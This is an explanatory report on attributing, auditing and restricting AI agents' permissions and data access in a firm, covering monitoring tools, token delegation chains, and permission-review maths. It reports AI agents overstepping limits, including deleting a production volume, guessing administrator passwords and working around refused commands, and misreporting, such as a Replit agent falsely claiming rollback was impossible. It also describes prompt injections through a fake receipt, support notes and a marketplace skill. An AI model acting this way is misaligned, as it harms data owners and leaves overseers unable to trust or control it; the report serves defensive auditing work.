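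The network entries are based on how Comet works. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The shopping site therefore receives requests from the user's own computer, while the traffic that reveals the agent goes to Perplexity and is normally encrypted. DTEX's *Uncovering the Top Risks of AI Agents and How to Mitigate Them*, an advisory from a seller of monitoring software, recommends inspecting web traffic so that investigators can read what users ask browser agents to do. A real drawback is that this would also expose a great deal of employees' other browsing.

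The browser's entry is by far the strongest evidence, since it ties the agent to a click on that particular report. Without it, and without readable traffic, the firm would know only that the agent was running when the export happened. Priya might have asked it to research a prospect in one tab while she exported the list herself in another, and both tabs would share her session and network address. If the agent acted every ten seconds, every click Priya made would fall within five seconds of one of its actions, so timing alone could not distinguish her clicks from the agent's. Clocks on different systems can also disagree by a second or two, which is enough to reverse the apparent order of the instruction and the export.

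Timing is better evidence when the agent takes over the whole computer. DTEX examined a desktop agent that controlled the mouse and keyboard. Its activity looked the same as the user's, but the user couldn't do other work while it ran. The agent therefore probably did whatever happened between the start and end of its process, except where its developers had let the user step in, for instance to solve a captcha.

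The firm could also check whether Priya was using her mouse at 11:04:09. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent* traced the difference between agents and people to automation tools generating clicks in software rather than through a physical device. If the laptop's monitoring software records hardware input and recorded none at that moment, Priya is less likely to have clicked "Export". Not all monitoring software records this, and some firms would rightly hesitate to collect it.

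Even proof that the agent clicked wouldn't show whether Priya had told it to export the list. The firm would need a content log to find the reason for the export, as with the payroll read.

### Recorded, correlated or inferred

An investigator should state how strong an attribution is, and a simple scale with three grades will do.

An attribution is *recorded by the service* when the service's own log entry names the agent, as in GitHub's agent events. This is the strongest grade, but its reliability depends on how the service got the name. A name taken from a credential is hard to fake without stealing the credential, whereas any program can put a false name in its user-agent string.

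It is *correlated* when no single entry names the agent but separate records share a specific detail, such as a run number, token identifier or report identifier. Priya's export reaches this grade if the agent's action history and Salesforce's entry refer to the same report and no other export of that report matches. Salesforce leaves the login-session fields empty for scheduled reports and dashboard refreshes, so an investigator can't rely on those fields for every report. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a guide from a company that sells identity software, recommends passing one identifier for the agent's run through every step from the permission request to the final call.

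Everything else is *inferred*, for example, because the agent was running, the action resembles its usual work, or the clicks were suspiciously regular. An inference may justify pausing the agent while someone checks, but it is a poor basis for accusing Priya of lying or telling 4,200 customers that an AI took their data.

### Finding agents that nobody registered

So far the firm has known which agents it had, but an employee can install one without telling anybody or write one in a few dozen lines of code. In *Detecting Shadow AI* (November 2026), Canale and Soulis tested whether software on a Windows computer could find such unsanctioned agents.

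Agents keep a connection to a remote service open and run commands between exchanges, but Canale and Soulis argue that ordinary programs do this too. They distinguish a program's behaviour, which includes the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, from its identity, which covers the names of the software and of the remote service. If an agent and an ordinary program are "behavioural twins", meaning they behave identically, a detector that uses only behaviour must either flag both or miss both. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that finer behavioural signs, such as the rhythm in which a model's reply arrives, could still distinguish agents from ordinary programs.

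Their own program, Agent Detector, therefore starts by identifying the agent. It checks whether a process is connected to a known AI service, using a catalogue of 184 address entries, and then whether that process also runs commands. It also reads configuration files and traces of installed software, but not prompts or documents.

The test set had 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that weren't agents, and nine ordinary workloads. The synthetic agents were scripts that contacted AI services or stand-ins for them, and most also ran harmless commands. Three of the ordinary workloads ran the agents' own scripts against services unrelated to AI. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times on one laptop and counted the majority result. For comparison, they also tested two simple behavioural rules. The narrower rule flagged any script-running program, such as Python, that had a web connection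 and had started a command shell, and the broader rule applied the same test to every program.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Ordinary workloads flagged (of 9) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower behavioural rule | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Broader behavioural rule | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Agent Detector, standard user | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent Detector, administrator | 11 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

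Precision is the share of flagged programs that were agents, and recall is the share of agents the detector flagged. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`, a command programmers routinely use to download code. On the same laptop, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop.

Canale and Soulis warn that the figures describe their test bench and not a population of real computers. They had corrected Agent Detector after earlier versions failed on some of the same cases. In the standard-user runs, it found two of the agents only three times out of five. In the tests, Agent Detector scanned each agent within seconds of its start, while a deployed copy would scan hourly. Of 40 scans at random moments, 15 found an agent that connected only intermittently. Some AI services share their network addresses with other sites, and Agent Detector could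 no longer identify connections to those services after about five minutes. It missed an agent that ran for five seconds, another inside a Linux virtual machine, and a third that reached its model through an unlisted relay server.

Agent Detector wouldn't have resolved Priya's case either, because it deliberately ignores browsers' connections to AI services. It could report an AI browser on the laptop but not connect it to the export. It also shows employees a notice about unapproved agents and logs their acceptance, but Canale and Soulis point out that any program running under the employee's account, including the agent, could write that acceptance.

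In an early run, Agent Detector assigned a tool server from one test to the AI coding agent that was running the tests, because that agent was the nearest program with a connection to a model in the chain of programs that started the server. The assignment correctly described what happened on the machine, since the coding agent had indirectly started the server, but it was wrong for the experiment.

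### When agents hand work to other agents

An orchestrating agent divides a task and passes the parts to other agents. Suppose the office manager asks contracts-bot to find expiring contracts and write to the suppliers, and contracts-bot passes the writing to a second agent, mail-bot. If mail-bot uses its own account, the mail server records mail-bot as the sender. The office manager's name appears two steps earlier, in a trace that the mail server's administrators may never see.

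*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that every consequential action should be traceable to a human principal. It finds few documented deployments that reliably combine this traceability with limits on what the person delegated and a way to contest the result. Agents that receive delegated work may have separate credentials and memories, so the link to the person is lost unless it is passed along with the work.

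RFC 8693 allows one `act` field inside another for this purpose. The relevant part of mail-bot's token could look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "office-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-bot",
    "act": { "sub": "contracts-bot" }
  }
}
```

The office manager remains the subject. The outermost `act` names the agent now making the request, and the `act` nested inside it names the agent that handed over the work. A service deciding whether to allow the email must consider only the current actor and the token's main fields. The earlier actors are included for information, which an investigator needs.

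Short names are enough inside one firm, but two organisations could each have an agent called mail-bot, so the proposal pairs each agent's name with the organisation or system whose naming scheme it belongs to. McGuinness gives the example of Alice, who authorises an agent to book a business trip. The request goes from her employer's systems to a booking company and then to that company's internal tools. Every organisation along the way issues a new token and must keep Alice as its subject. Each must also pass on the run identifier, because Alice may have started five bookings with the same agent that day.

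A nested list of agents is not conclusive evidence of who delegated to whom. IETF's *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), another draft, notes that RFC 8693 has no standard way to preserve and validate the delegation path across a series of token exchanges, and proposes six ways to add one. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* warns that the nested steps have no integrity protection, so someone could assemble a chain of delegations that never happened. The firm can check a suspicious chain against the authorisation server's log if the server recorded each exchange when it issued the new token.

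Some work doesn't form a chain. If the office manager and a buyer both ask contracts-bot to write to the same supplier, the agent may sensibly combine their requests into one email, but the token can name only one subject. The agent's trace would have to link that email to both requests, or the firm could make the agent send two emails.

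## Comparing granted permissions with the permissions used

Once the firm can tell which log entries belong to contracts-bot, it can compare them with the agent's permissions. This requires a list of what the agent could do and a list of what it did, both covering the same period. The firm also has to put both lists into the same terms, and many of the mistakes happen in this step.

### Building the two lists

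The first list holds the agent's effective permissions, including any it inherited or found. On AWS, compiling it is partly automatic. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* describes an analyser that combines all the policies affecting an account to calculate its total permissions on resources the customer selects. But the analyser covers only AWS policies, so it would miss a payroll password in a text file. Parkinson and colleagues warn that credentials inside tools, and tokens that tool servers keep, can give an agent more authority than its issuer has on record. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes also checking cached login sessions. The list is therefore an estimate, more likely to be too short than too long.

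The firm builds the second list from the log by translating each entry into an operation on a resource, the same unit it used for the permissions. Tuesday's entry at 14:12, `read_file` on `payroll/salaries.xlsx`, becomes "read, payroll folder". Some actions take several units. To move a file out of payroll, for example, an agent must read it, delete it there and write it somewhere else.

The best unit for counting permissions is the smallest one that the system can grant or withhold. If the drive sets permissions by folder and the firm counts them by file, every contract that contracts-bot didn't open will look like an unused permission, even though nobody could remove access to that file alone.

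Refused requests are worth keeping, but on a separate list, because an agent that tried to open a file and failed didn't use the permission. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) scores an agent's blocked commands as well as its successful ones, because a blocked command does no damage but still shows that the agent tried to use authority the task didn't justify.

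Finally, the firm chooses a period and uses the permissions in force during that period. If an administrator removed access to the marketing folder in May, comparing April's reads with June's permissions would make authorized reads look like a break-in.

### What each difference calls for

Suppose the drive has 20 folders and the firm reviews the log for one quarter. Contracts-bot has 20 granted permissions (G), one to read each folder. It has 21 effective permissions (E), because it can also edit salaries with the password someone left in a text file. Its task requires one permission (R), reading the contracts folder. The log shows two exercised permissions (U), reading contracts and reading payroll.

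| Difference | Meaning | In the example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| E minus U | The permission gap | 18 folders, and editing salaries | Ask the owner which permissions to remove |
| U minus R | Use beyond the task | Reading payroll | Find out why the agent did it |
| U minus G | Use outside the recorded grant | None | If there is any, find the route at once |
| R minus E | Needed but missing | None | If there is any, grant it or change the task |

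The permission gap is rarely urgent, because nothing has happened yet. The firm can address it at the next review, starting with the permissions that could do the most damage. Here that means changing the payroll password and deleting the text file before dealing with the 18 readable folders.

When an agent has used permissions beyond what its task needed, it may have made a mistake or followed a planted instruction, or the firm may have described the task too narrowly. Someone has to read the trace to find out which.

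When an agent uses a permission outside its recorded grant, there are three likely explanations. The agent may have found a hidden route, such as a stray credential, or bypassed a control that should have stopped it. Alternatively, the inventory may be wrong, perhaps because nobody recorded that the account had joined a group. The firm should assume a hidden route until it has ruled one out, because a working credential in the wrong place can lead to harm within seconds, and checking group memberships takes only minutes. Whatever the explanation, if the permission is missing from E, the firm should add it and rerun the comparison.

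A missing permission can be harmful, because an agent that can't do part of its job may look for another way to finish it, as the PocketOS agent did.

Tu and Tu set R in advance by giving each of their 2,000 synthetic tasks a reviewed limit on the authority it needed. If the task was to read a bug report and suggest a fix, for instance, reading was enough and any write counted as excess. This is practical for a test suite but less so for an office where people constantly create new tasks.

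*SkillScope* removes an action and checks whether the task still succeeds. If it does, the action was unnecessary. *SkillScope* also flags any action that the user's request didn't authorise. One skill in the study, "deep-work", draws a chart of the user's hours of concentrated work. It also instructs the agent to gather the computer's command history and send the report to an outside Telegram account, neither of which is needed to produce the chart.

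*SkillScope* judged 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces to be over-privileged, or nearly 10%. That count deserves some caution because the team tested the method's accuracy on 100 over-privileged and 100 clean skills. Clean skills make up a far larger share of a marketplace, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the skills flagged there.

### Counting a GitHub token two ways

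The choice of unit matters a great deal for the GitHub coding assistant that Parkinson and colleagues describe. Its token gives it access to about 40 tools, and summarising one repository's open issues takes two of them. If the assistant uses only those two, it leaves about 38 unused, or 95%, including all 16 that can write.

But the token also covers every repository the user can reach, 50 of them in the paper's worked example. If each tool on each repository counts as one permission, E is about 2,000 and the gap is 1,998, or 99.9%. This slightly overcounts, because a few tools don't act on a repository. The agent and its token are the same in both counts, so a percentage of unused permissions means little without knowing what counts as one permission.

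Counting by repository is also the better way to catch an attack. In the reported case where a planted instruction made an agent read its user's private repositories, the agent could have used the same reading tools it needed for its real task. A comparison by tool name might miss those reads, but a comparison by tool and repository would put them in U minus R. They would not appear in U minus G, because the token allowed them.

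A token limited to reading that one repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. R therefore has to be set for each task, while the permission gap is only meaningful when measured over a period long enough to include the agent's usual range of tasks.

### Permissions that outlast their use

An agent may need every one of its permissions at some point in a task and still hold most of them at the wrong time. Yu and colleagues measure this with Capability-Step Exposure (CSE). At each step of the task, they count the permissions the agent could use but didn't need at that step, and then they add up the counts. In the notation used here, for a task with T steps:

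CSE = |E₁ minus R₁| + |E₂ minus R₂| + … + |E_T minus R_T|

The vertical bars mean "the number of permissions in". The example has three steps that each need one permission: reading a file, changing a configuration and sending a message.

- If the agent gets all three permissions at the start and keeps them, it has two it doesn't need at every step, so the score is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.
- If it gets each permission when first needed and keeps it, the score is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.
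- If each permission expires at the end of its step, the score is 0.

All three rules allow every action in the task, so a log of allowed and refused calls would look the same under each one.

Yu and colleagues then ran 12 simulated workflows covering storage, communication and cloud operations. They added a fourth rule, full access, which gives the agent every permission in the simulated domain. The table splits each average score by whether the agent would need the surplus permission later, had finished with it, or never needed it.

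| Rule | Average CSE | Needed later | No longer needed | Never needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 117.33 | 13 | 13 | 91.33 |
| All task permissions at the start | 26 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Granted when first needed, then kept | 13 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Expires after each step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This split is more useful than the totals because each column has a different remedy. A narrower grant removes permissions the agent never needs, a later grant removes those it gets too early, and an expiry date removes those it no longer needs. Under each of the first three rules, the agent kept the same number of permissions that it no longer needed, although the rules' totals differ by a factor of nine.

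The totals follow almost entirely from arithmetic. When a workflow has n steps and each needs one new permission, granting everything at the start scores n(n − 1), and granting on demand scores half that. Equal numbers of workflows with four, five, six and seven steps would average 26 for granting at the start and 13 for granting on demand. The full-access score depends on how many permissions the simulation contained, which was about 22 per workflow. Yu and colleagues say that the totals result from how the simulation was built and don't estimate how real agents behave.

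They also wrote the workflows themselves and left out retries, branches and any permission that the agent needs twice. A real agent often rereads a file after changing it, and a permission that expired after the first read would block the second. The zero score also depends on giving the rule advance information about what each step needs, and no deployed system has that information.

In a separate test, a small language model, Qwen2 7B, handled simulated mail by reading a message, drafting a reply, sending it and archiving the original. After the model sent the approved reply, it received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send a second email to an outsider. The model tried to send that email in all 12 runs that included the receipt. It succeeded in the nine runs where it still had permission to send, but not in the three where that permission had expired. It finished its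 real task every time.

This is a good demonstration that expiry can contain an attack, but it covers one model, one workflow and one planted message. The timing of that message also helped the defense. The simulation mostly controlled permissions by name rather than by recipient, so a planted instruction that reached the agent just before the approved send might have succeeded.

### Removing what an agent doesn't use

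IAM Access Analyzer, AWS's tool for reviewing accounts and permissions, automates part of the comparison between granted and used permissions. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, it reads the policies attached to each role to determine which services and actions the role can use. It then checks when the role last tried to use each one, and reports the permission as unused if there was no attempt during the chosen period. It also reports unused roles, passwords and access keys.

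The default period is 90 days. According to AWS's *Unused access findings*, the version built into Security Hub doesn't let customers change the period and repeats the analysis every 24 hours.

The result is narrower than E minus U. AWS lists several limits on the underlying data:

- It doesn't record individual data events such as reading a stored file. If contracts-bot's files were on AWS, the analyser couldn't tell the firm whether the agent used its permission to read them.
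- It includes refused requests to a service, so an agent that tried a service and failed can appear to have used it.
- It doesn't track `iam:PassRole`, the permission to hand a role to an AWS service. This is a serious omission because the service can then act with that role's permissions.
- It leaves out access that comes from a policy on the resource itself. If the payroll storage had its own policy admitting contracts-bot, that access wouldn't appear.

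The analyser that calculates total effective permissions is a separate product feature, and it doesn't report which permissions are used. A customer who wants to see the full gap between granted and used permissions has to combine the findings of both features.

AWS can also draft a new policy from an agent's past activity. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, the customer selects up to 90 days of logs, the tool drafts a policy covering the services and actions it finds, and the customer reviews and edits the draft. The review is essential for agents that work with files. The same document says the tool doesn't identify individual data events, so a draft for contracts-bot could omit the one permission its job requires.

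GitHub (2023) released a similar tool for workflows, the automated jobs that test and publish code. It monitors a workflow's runs and recommends the minimum permissions its access token needs.

*AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, part of AWS's guidance on agents, recommends scheduled human reviews as well as automated analysis, rather than acting on such findings automatically. A reviewer may know that the agent will need an unused permission for upcoming work, or that its role in the business has changed. The guidance also warns against relying on people alone, because they review too seldom to notice permissions accumulating. It recommends more frequent reviews for agents that can change production data than for agents that only look things up. It also suggests an immediate alert whenever someone changes an agent's permissions.

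Parkinson and colleagues propose that owners review added permissions in the same way as removals. If an agent keeps asking for the same temporary permission, their proposed system suggests making it permanent, but the owner decides. Frequent use shows that the agent needs the permission, but holding it all the time may still be unsafe.

### When an unused permission is still needed

How often would a 90-day review flag a permission that the agent does need? Suppose the agent uses the permission at random moments, at a steady average rate. The chance that a review period contains no use at all is:

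P(no use) = e^(−length of period ÷ average interval between uses)

If the agent uses the permission once every 90 days on average, the probability that a 90-day period will include no use of it is e⁻¹, or about 37%. If the agent uses it once a year, the probability is e^(−90/365), or about 78%. If an agent has 20 permissions and uses each about once a quarter, a single review would list about seven as unused.

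Daily checks make removal riskier still, because any 90-day pause in use triggers a finding. A permission used every 90 days on average has about a 96% chance of at least one such pause in a year, so a firm that removed permissions as soon as a finding appeared would almost certainly remove this one.

A longer period reduces the chance that a permission the agent uses will look unused, but only slowly. The period has to be about three times the average interval between uses to bring that chance down to 5%, which means three years of logs for a permission used once a year on average. AWS tracks the use of services for at least 400 days, and over 400 days the same permission would still have a 33% chance of looking unused.

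Office work isn't random, so a rule can perform better or worse than the formula predicts. Suppose contracts-bot does all its work on the first day of each quarter. Its July and October runs are 92 days apart, so a 90-day rule would report its access to the contracts folder as unused at the end of September, a day or two before the next run. An administrator who knows the schedule would ignore the finding, but a script that automatically removes unused access would break the October run.

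A permission can look unused because its use isn't logged. If the drive doesn't record reads, every read permission looks unused, however often the agent uses it. Before removing a permission, the firm should try the operation it allows and check that an entry appears in the log.

Emergency permissions are harder to judge by usage because everyone hopes they will go unused. An agent that looks after a database may have permission to restore it from a backup and go two years without doing so. That permission is the best candidate for removal according to the usage figures. But if the firm removes it, the agent will lack it during an outage, when the administrator who could grant it again may be busy or locked out.

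An agent that needs a permission only in emergencies, such as permission to restore a backup, doesn't necessarily need to hold it all the time. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* recommends granting high-risk permissions on demand and for a limited time. This suits emergencies if the approval process works when other systems are down. A practice restore every few months would test that and also leave evidence in the log that someone still relies on the permission.

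For ordinary permissions, the firm can suspend access before deleting it and tell the owner how to get it back. If a quarterly job then fails, restoring the permission takes a few minutes. The firm would also learn that the job still needs the permission, which it couldn't have learned from the usage log.

### How much excess there is

Writers on this subject often repeat that identities use only 1% of their permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite the figure as one vendor's analysis, and their source is a Microsoft blog post dated 30 March (Microsoft, 2023). The post takes the figure from Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which Simons (2023) had announced two days earlier. The report draws on more than 500 risk assessments. It also advertises Microsoft's product for managing permissions and ends by inviting readers to try it.

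The figure is less startling given what went into it. The report counts more than 40,000 permissions across the three largest cloud platforms and classes over half of identities as "super admins", with access to all permissions and resources. An administrator with 40,000 permissions who used 400 different ones in a quarter would still have used only 1%. More than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in 90 days. The identities were people and ordinary software, and the report doesn't mention AI agents.

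Other sellers' figures are also low, but they measure different things. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* put use at 2% of 51,000 permissions. Dark Reading's *Cloud apps still demand way more privileges than they use* quotes the security company Permiso, which put use at 5.3% across all users and roles. These figures support the conclusion that most cloud accounts have many permissions they rarely or never use, but they don't establish a trend, such as use doubling between Microsoft's last two reports.

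The evidence on GitHub workflows comes from academic researchers, and its unit of measurement is much clearer. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories and found that 99.8% of the workflows were over-privileged, with read-write instead of read-only access to the repository.

A rate that close to 100% usually results from a default setting, as it did here. In February 2023, GitHub (2023) called its read-write default too permissive and changed it to read-only for new organisations, but did not change it for existing ones. The 99.8% is therefore a poor guide to workflows that people have set up since. It is better evidence that people seldom narrow a default that works, which matters for any company choosing a new agent's default permissions.

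Those studies measured the excess permissions that accounts held. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents chose tools with more authority than a task needed. In June 2026 they gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow-authority tools and three broad-authority tools, any of which could complete it. In one task, the agent had to change an employee's manager, either through the personnel system's normal form, which sends notifications and keeps an audit log, or by writing straight to the employee database.

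The narrow tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Errors made GPT-5.2 much more likely to choose a broad tool. It chose one immediately in only 5 tasks, but did so in another 13 after one narrow tool had failed and in another 35 after two had failed.

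For *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on eight models in October. Qwen3-8B made an over-privileged choice in 56.6% of tasks when every narrow tool failed on its first call, and used a broad tool in 8.1% when nothing failed. The headline rates therefore describe agents whose narrow tools fail at first, and an agent with reliable tools would probably make over-privileged choices much less often.

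In another respect, the original measure was too lenient. It stopped counting over-privileged choices once the agent had tried all three narrow tools, even though retrying any of them would have worked. By that measure, the model Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice in 18.0% of tasks in the October tests, but it used a broad tool at some point in 87.3%.

Labelling each tool with its level of privilege helped somewhat. For the large model Qwen3.5-397B, labels cut the over-privileged rate from 38.4% to 19.1%, mostly because the model tried more of the narrow tools before moving to a broad one anyway. When the researchers also told it to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after an error, the share of tasks it completed without a broad tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. All of these models have successors, which may behave differently.

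An agent's choice of which permissions to use creates a problem for any review that relies on usage. If an agent habitually writes to the employee database when the normal form would do, its log shows regular use of the database permission and no use of the form. After 90 days, an automated review would keep the permission to write to the database and propose removing the permission to use the form.

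## Watching sensitive data being read, changed and deleted

To find out whose records an agent affected and whether anyone can restore the data, the firm has to connect its logs to the data itself, because the agent's permissions and usage counts don't show either.

### From a file number to someone's bank details

When contracts-bot opened the payroll spreadsheet, the drive logged the file's name and its identifier, say 8841. Neither proves that the file held anything sensitive. But a classification tool has labelled file 8841 "confidential, bank details" in the firm's data catalogue and noted that it covers 40 people. A monitoring program looks up the identifier in the catalogue and reports that contracts-bot read a file containing the bank details of 40 people.

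The lookup fails if the log and the catalogue identify the file differently. If both use paths and someone moves the file between scans, the program finds no label and may treat the file as harmless. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), who make a database tool, describe a similar problem in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*. They gave small language models everyday jobs on nine kinds of database and compared each database before and after. In one trial, an agent renamed the orders table, and the scoring program counted the table as lost although every row was intact. That verdict was defensible, since the shop's software would also have failed to find the orders.

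The label may be wrong. A tool that searches for patterns of digits can miss account numbers in a scanned letter, so an agent can read the letter without raising an alert. The tool can also label a blank payroll form confidential because of its column headings.

Labels also change. If someone deletes the bank details from the spreadsheet on Wednesday and the tool lowers its label, anyone who checks Tuesday's read against Thursday's catalogue will wrongly conclude that the read was harmless. If the tool instead first labels the file on Thursday, the label correctly shows what the agent could have seen, but it would be unfair to expect an alert on Tuesday, when the file had no label. The firm therefore needs dated labels, or a log that stores the label in force at the time of each action.

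Even a correct label doesn't show that the agent used the sensitive part of a file. If the spreadsheet also had a sheet of office phone numbers, contracts-bot might have opened it for those, and the drive would log the same read. The agent's trace may show which rows reached the model. Kaya and colleagues measured the difference between seeing sensitive data and using it by planting an administrator's password in a database table. They recorded whether the password appeared in the text a tool returned, and whether the agent then logged in with it. Agents with restricted permissions saw the password in 106 trials and used it in 24, but an alert for "agent read a password" would have looked the same in all 106.

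### Reads

The raw event for a read records the principal, operation, resource, time and result. The table applies six measures to the payroll read and two other invented events.

| | Read | Change | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | contracts-bot reads the payroll spreadsheet | Payslip agent updates staff bank account numbers | Records agent deletes old personnel files |
| Records touched | 40 rows | 40 rows | 310 files |
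| Distinct people affected | 40 | 40 | 12 |
| Sensitivity | Bank details | Bank details | Health and disciplinary records |
| Novelty | Agent's first payroll read | Agent's first change to this column | Same job ran last month |
| Failed attempts beforehand | None | None | One, on a locked file |
| Rate | 40 rows in a second | 40 rows in a second | 310 files in a minute |
| Innocent activity that looks the same | A backup program copying the drive | A migration to a new number format | A scheduled retention job |

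Records and people need separate counts. If contracts-bot read the spreadsheet ten times, that would be 400 row reads but still only 40 people affected, and the firm needs the number of people when it decides whom to tell.

Failed attempts are easy to overlook because they do no damage. Kaya and colleagues set one task that the agents' permissions didn't allow, and hid a password that would have made it possible. The agents never found the password in that task, but in 127 of 288 trials they guessed at administrator accounts, and the database refused every guess. A firm that logged only successful operations would have had no record of these guesses.

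A nightly backup program looks suspicious on nearly every measure because it reads every file on the drive, including sensitive ones, as fast as the drive allows. The exception is novelty, since it did the same thing the night before. The section after next covers how often such activity causes false alarms.

### Scoring what a query returned

In *M-Score*, Harel, Shabtai and colleagues (2012) proposed a single number for how much harm a human insider with legitimate access could do with a table of data. A simple row count would give a salary the same importance as a desk number. Their approach examines the data a query returns, whereas many detectors looked for oddly worded queries, according to *M-score*, Ben-Gurion University's summary of the idea.

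Eng (2020), in *tkl-Score*, sets out the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

M-score = n^(1/x) × the highest value, among the returned records, of [min(1, S) ÷ D]

- n is the number of records returned.
- S is the total weight of a record's sensitive values. An expert gives each value a weight between 0 and 1.
- D is the number of records in the full table that share the record's identifying details, such as job and city. A person who is one of eight is harder to pick out than a person who is the only one.
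- x is a setting of 1 or more. The larger it is, the less the number of records matters.

Suppose an agent queries the payroll for job titles and salaries, without names, and the firm gives each salary a weight of 0.5. Eight of the 40 employees are warehouse assistants and one is the finance director. If the agent queries two of the warehouse assistants, the highest record score is 0.5 ÷ 8, or 0.0625. If it queries everyone, the highest record score is 0.5 ÷ 1, or 0.5, because the finance director is the only person with that job title.

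| Result | Records | Highest record score | M-score, x = 1 | M-score, x = 2 | M-score, very large x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two warehouse assistants | 2 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.0625 |
| Everyone | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 3.16 | 0.5 |

The larger result has 20 times as many records and, with x set to 1, scores 160 times as high. The ranking seems about right, but the scores have no natural unit, and Eng points out that the choice of x is arbitrary.

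Eng's more serious objection is that the formula treats every record as if it had the highest score in the set. If one record scores 1 and nine others score 0.0001 each, the M-score at x = 1 is 10, the same as for ten records that each score 1. A later measure, L-Severity, adds up the record scores instead, which would give about 1 here.

Scoring each query separately can also miss gradual exposure. If an agent fetches the payroll one row at a time, no query scores above 0.5, so an alarm set at 5 would not go off. *TM-Score*, by Vartanian and Shabtai, extends the scoring to text and addresses this kind of exposure, where an insider sees a little more with each authorised access. For an agent, it makes sense to score everything it has read in the session, counting repeated records once.

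Nobody appears to have published a test of the M-score on AI agents. *SafeToolBench* (2025) has a coarser scheme for agents. It gives a tool call 0 to 3 points for the sensitivity of the data in its parameters and uses a similar scale for how hard the action is to undo. Because it rates the request, it can work before the call runs, but it can't account for how many people's records the call returns.

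### Changes

A typical log entry for a change records that the payslip agent updated 40 rows in the bank account column. The principal, column, row count and speed would be the same whether the firm had asked the agent to convert the account numbers to the international format or a planted instruction had told it to replace them all with a thief's account number.

The migration would leave 40 different new account numbers, rather than the single one left by the theft. A log of old and new values would reveal this immediately, but like any content log, it would be another copy of the payroll. The firm can log keyed hashes of the values instead, because it only needs to count the distinct new ones.

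Counting doesn't help with every case. *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes a scenario in which a prompt hidden in a support ticket leads an agent to encrypt every customer email address in a database. The agent uses ordinary database operations, so software that watches for suspicious new programs finds none. A company that encrypts the same column to protect its customers would produce much the same updates. The two cases differ in whether anyone approved the project and whether the company holds the key.

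### Deletions

Deletion events vary widely in how much data they destroy. If an agent deletes rows one by one, the log may contain an entry for each, but dropping a whole table or storage volume may produce a single entry with an identifier and no record count. An alert that fires at 100 deletions a minute would miss that single entry. To know how many records were deleted, the firm needs an inventory from before the deletion.

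A monitor that searches only for delete commands can miss deletions that the log records as other operations. In one of Kaya and colleagues' trials, an agent changed how long a ClickHouse database kept its records, and ClickHouse immediately began deleting the older orders. In other trials, agents working on the search database OpenSearch marked records as deleted by updating them.

The records agent may have deleted the 310 files as part of a retention job, which erases personal data once the firm no longer has a reason to keep it. The firm can check by comparing the deleted files with the retention rule. If the rule covers people who left more than six years ago, even one deleted file about a current employee shows that the agent did something other than apply the rule.

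A refused command deserves particular attention when the agent then uses a permitted one to similar effect. Kaya and colleagues restricted some agents to least privilege, which let them delete rows but not drop or empty tables. In a task about freeing disk space, some of these agents tried to drop or empty a table, were refused, and deleted rows from the same table instead. This happened in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL databases and 8 of 36 on MySQL databases. Each deletion was permitted, but the sequence shows an agent working around a control.

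In the same study, least privilege did little to protect the original records on several systems. On PostgreSQL, agents permanently destroyed some original records in 21 of 432 trials with full permissions and in 21 of 432 with restricted permissions. About half of the full-permission cases occurred when agents were asked to summarise five support notes, one of which contained a planted instruction to delete cancelled orders.

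The agents' own reports were also unreliable. In at least a fifth of the trials where an agent did damage, it left no usable report, usually because it had run out of turns. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, and larger ones may well report better. But Kaya and colleagues also cite a July 2025 case in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database and told its user that a rollback was impossible, although the rollback later worked.

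### PocketOS, April 2026

The PocketOS deletion is the best-known case of this kind, and both the founder, Jer Crane, and the hosting company, Railway, have written about it. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that it happened on a Friday afternoon, which his other dates place on 24 April. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway storage volume.

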